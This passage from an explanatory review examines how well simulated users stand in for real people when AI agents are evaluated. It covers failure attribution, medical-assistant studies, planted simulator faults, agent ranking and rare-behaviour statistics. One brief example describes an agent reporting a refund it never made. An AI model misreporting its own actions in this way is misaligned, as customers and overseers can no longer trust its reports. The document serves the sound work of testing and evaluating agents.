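Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively.

The frequency of the agent's mistakes also differed. The agent gave wrong or incomplete information in 31.4% of simulated tasks, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% across the human groups. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% with people. Simulation therefore overstated how often the first problem occurs with people and understated the second, but both problems occurred with both kinds of partner.

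A more careful agent might have prevented some of the failures that customers caused. The human results also have a weakness, since paid participants don't really need what they ask for and may forget part of a request more easily than a real customer who wants a refund.

People can also fail after the agent has given a good answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model. In a separate test, simulated patients consulted the same models:

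| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of their conversations with people, but people included one in their answers about half as often. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

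Simulated patients varied too little to show whether the same failures occur with people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted in which scenarios people would struggle to choose the right care, and did not predict in which they would struggle to name conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios. The models date from 2024, and better simulated patients might have predicted people's failures more accurately.

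### Averages, outcomes and particular mistakes

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) separately measured whether simulators reproduce the average result, the result of each conversation, and the agent's mistakes. They used 483 human conversations collected for the 451-person study, in which the agent's success rate was 61%.

When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer with ordinary instructions, the agent's success rate was within 9 points of its rate with people. The researchers also compared each person's conversation with a simulated one on the same task. Agreement on success or failure had a macro-F1 of 0.56, a score that gives both outcomes equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Random guesses with the right overall success rate would score about 0.50. When the agent was at fault in both conversations, agreement on the type of mistake was only 0.16.

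Their own method, CUE, encodes how a person behaved in a recorded conversation and turns this into instructions for the simulator. It raised the two agreement scores to 0.57 and 0.24. Another simulator, RealUserSim, came within 5 points of people's success rate but was off by 38 points on the share of failures caused by the customer, so a close match on success rate doesn't mean the failures have the same causes.

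Even a perfect simulator could not match every conversation, because people differ. In Dou, Galley and colleagues' *SimulatorArena* (2025), pairs of people worked separately on the same maths problem with the same AI tutor. In 12 of the 34 pairs, one person got the right answer and the other didn't. Part of the disagreement that Kantharuban and Mueller found is therefore ordinary human variation. A tester can still learn from one simulated conversation that a mistake is possible, but not that a particular person would run into it.

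### Planting faults in a simulator

Developers who want to choose a good simulator need a measure of quality, and the measure may itself overlook serious faults. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such measures by damaging a simulator on purpose. They used recorded sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games and documents. The test has four steps:

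1. A language model summarises the real user's goal, requirements and manner in a profile.
2. A simulator with this profile repeats the session with a new agent.
3. The researchers plant one fault in the simulator's set-up and repeat the session again, with the same opening message, files and agent.
4. Each quality measure scores both versions. It detects the fault if it gives the damaged version a reliably lower score.

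There were ten faults. Most would distort a search for failures in a predictable direction:

| Planted fault | Likely effect on a search for failures |
|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Hides that agent's failures |
| Approves broken work | Hides failures |
| Forgets the user's requirements | Hides violations of them |
| States every requirement at the start | Hides failures to ask |
| Helps the agent debug | Hides failures to find the cause |
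| Stops early | Hides failures that appear late |
| Stays dissatisfied, however good the work is | Creates false alarms |
| Pursues a changed goal | Tests a different task |
| Writes in a different style | Tests a different kind of user |
| Switches language | Tests a different kind of user |

The measures from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together, a test of coding agents, each detected six of the ten faults. Those from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five. The behaviour index from the 451-person study detected none. It compares average habits across many conversations, so it isn't designed to detect that one user has changed goals. Zhou and colleagues also tested only the index's behavioural part, without the comparisons of success rates and survey ratings.

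None of the four sets detected favouritism towards one agent, and some scores were higher when the simulated users had a fault. When all the simulated users in a group approved broken work, even VISTA's best measure rated that group above an undamaged one about 99% of the time. A user who accepts everything never contradicts its profile.

Zhou and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults. These measures compare the simulator's ranking of agents with a reference ranking, its general habits with those of real users, and each simulated conversation with the person it represents. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, and a set of measures gets credit if any one of them detects the fault. Judging single conversations is much harder. With a threshold that let through 5% of the conversations with faults in the individual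 user's behaviour, the team's best measure also rejected 90% of the undamaged simulated conversations.

Two faults in a simulator can cancel out. The undamaged simulator sent more messages than real users do, so stopping it early brought its sessions closer to a realistic length. As a result, the measures of general habits did not detect the early stop.

The researchers also found failures in simulators they had not damaged. In one case, a user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the images, while another delivered only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so a tester would not have learned from its feedback that the second agent had failed.

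### Ranking agents and finding candidates

Defenders of simulation can accept all this and reply that simulators don't need to match people exactly to be useful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* itself recommends comparing many agents with simulators and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. How closely a simulator must resemble people depends on its use:

| Use | What the simulator has to get right |
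|---|---|
| Estimating how often an agent succeeds | The average, even if errors on different tasks cancel out |
| Ranking agents | Their order, even if every score is too high |
| Predicting a particular failure | The behaviour that triggers it, in the situation where it matters |

A simulator's ranking of agents is reliable only if its errors affect the agents about equally. Suppose one agent succeeds with 70% of people and another with 60%. A simulator that adds 10 points to both scores ranks them correctly. But if the better agent leads because it asks for missing details, simulated customers who volunteer every detail could remove that lead.

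Neither the 451-person study nor *Lost in Simulation* can show whether this condition holds, because each paired people with a single agent. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine assistants. When simulators received detailed profiles of the users, the rank correlation between the simulators' ratings and people's ratings was 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents, where 1 would mean the same order. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation.

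Agreement with people was similar in *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models help people manage their emotions. Model rankings from two simulators had correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. But the two models that people ranked highest were only in the middle of both simulators' rankings, so two simulators can agree and still share an error.

Rankings of agents are least reliable when the agents perform about equally well, which is often when developers need them. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranked 25 agents by having a language model judge their conversations with simulated users. This ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking by automatically checked task success. But when two agents were nearly equal, the judge rated the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs with a large difference in performance. The task-success ranking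 did not come from people, so the high correlation doesn't show that people would rank the agents this way.

*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found a less consistent pattern for search assistants. Agreement with an official ranking of twelve systems was 0.66 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. Among the six closest systems, agreement fell to 0.33 on one year's data but was 0.87 on the next year's.

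A simulator that resembles people more closely doesn't always rank agents more accurately. Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions with nine agents. The simulator with the most realistic general habits had a τ of 0.44 with the reference ranking, which corresponds to 10 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. SimulatorArena's simulator was less realistic but had a τ of 0.67, which corresponds to 6 pairs in the wrong order.

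Results from a simulator call for especially careful interpretation if the assistant was trained with the same simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same assistant, one with a language model playing the user and the other with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so its higher scores in training brought no detectable benefit. The second won 58.1%. Assistants trained with role-playing models also did much worse when paired with the fine-tuned simulator, so a test with a simulator not used in training would have revealed the problem before the human study.

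A simulator needs the least realism when the tester uses it only to find candidate failures for further checks, because the tester doesn't rely on it to show that a failure is genuine or common. A false alarm wastes only the time needed to check it. Some candidates can be checked with almost no human involvement. If an agent reports a refund that it never made, the tester can confirm the mistake from the records and only has to judge whether a customer might plausibly have written the same messages. But if the failure depends on a strange sequence of replies, the tester needs evidence that people reply that way.

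### Behaviour that one user in 1,000 shows

A human study that doesn't reproduce a simulated failure may simply have been too small. Suppose one user in 1,000 behaves in the way that makes an agent fail. The probability that a random sample of 100 people includes no such user is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

so the study misses the behaviour about 90% of the time.

| People in the study | Chance of including no such user |
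|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 451 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

If the agent fails with such users only half the time, the 100-person study has about a 95% chance of seeing no failure. After 100 conversations without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%, which is 30 times the rate of the behaviour in this example. A study with no failures is therefore poor evidence that the simulated failure was a false alarm.

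It is better to check how the agent responds to a behaviour separately from how often people behave that way. A few participants can act out the behaviour to test the agent's response, as in the robot demonstrations, and records of real use can then show how common the behaviour is.

When a failure depends on what a user asks, developers can also try to estimate its frequency from tests too small for it to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce an unwanted response. The highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases, so developers can forecast for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. But the forecast extrapolates from the test queries. If those queries come from a simulator that never writes like some group of users, adding more of them won't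 reveal failures that only those users' queries cause.
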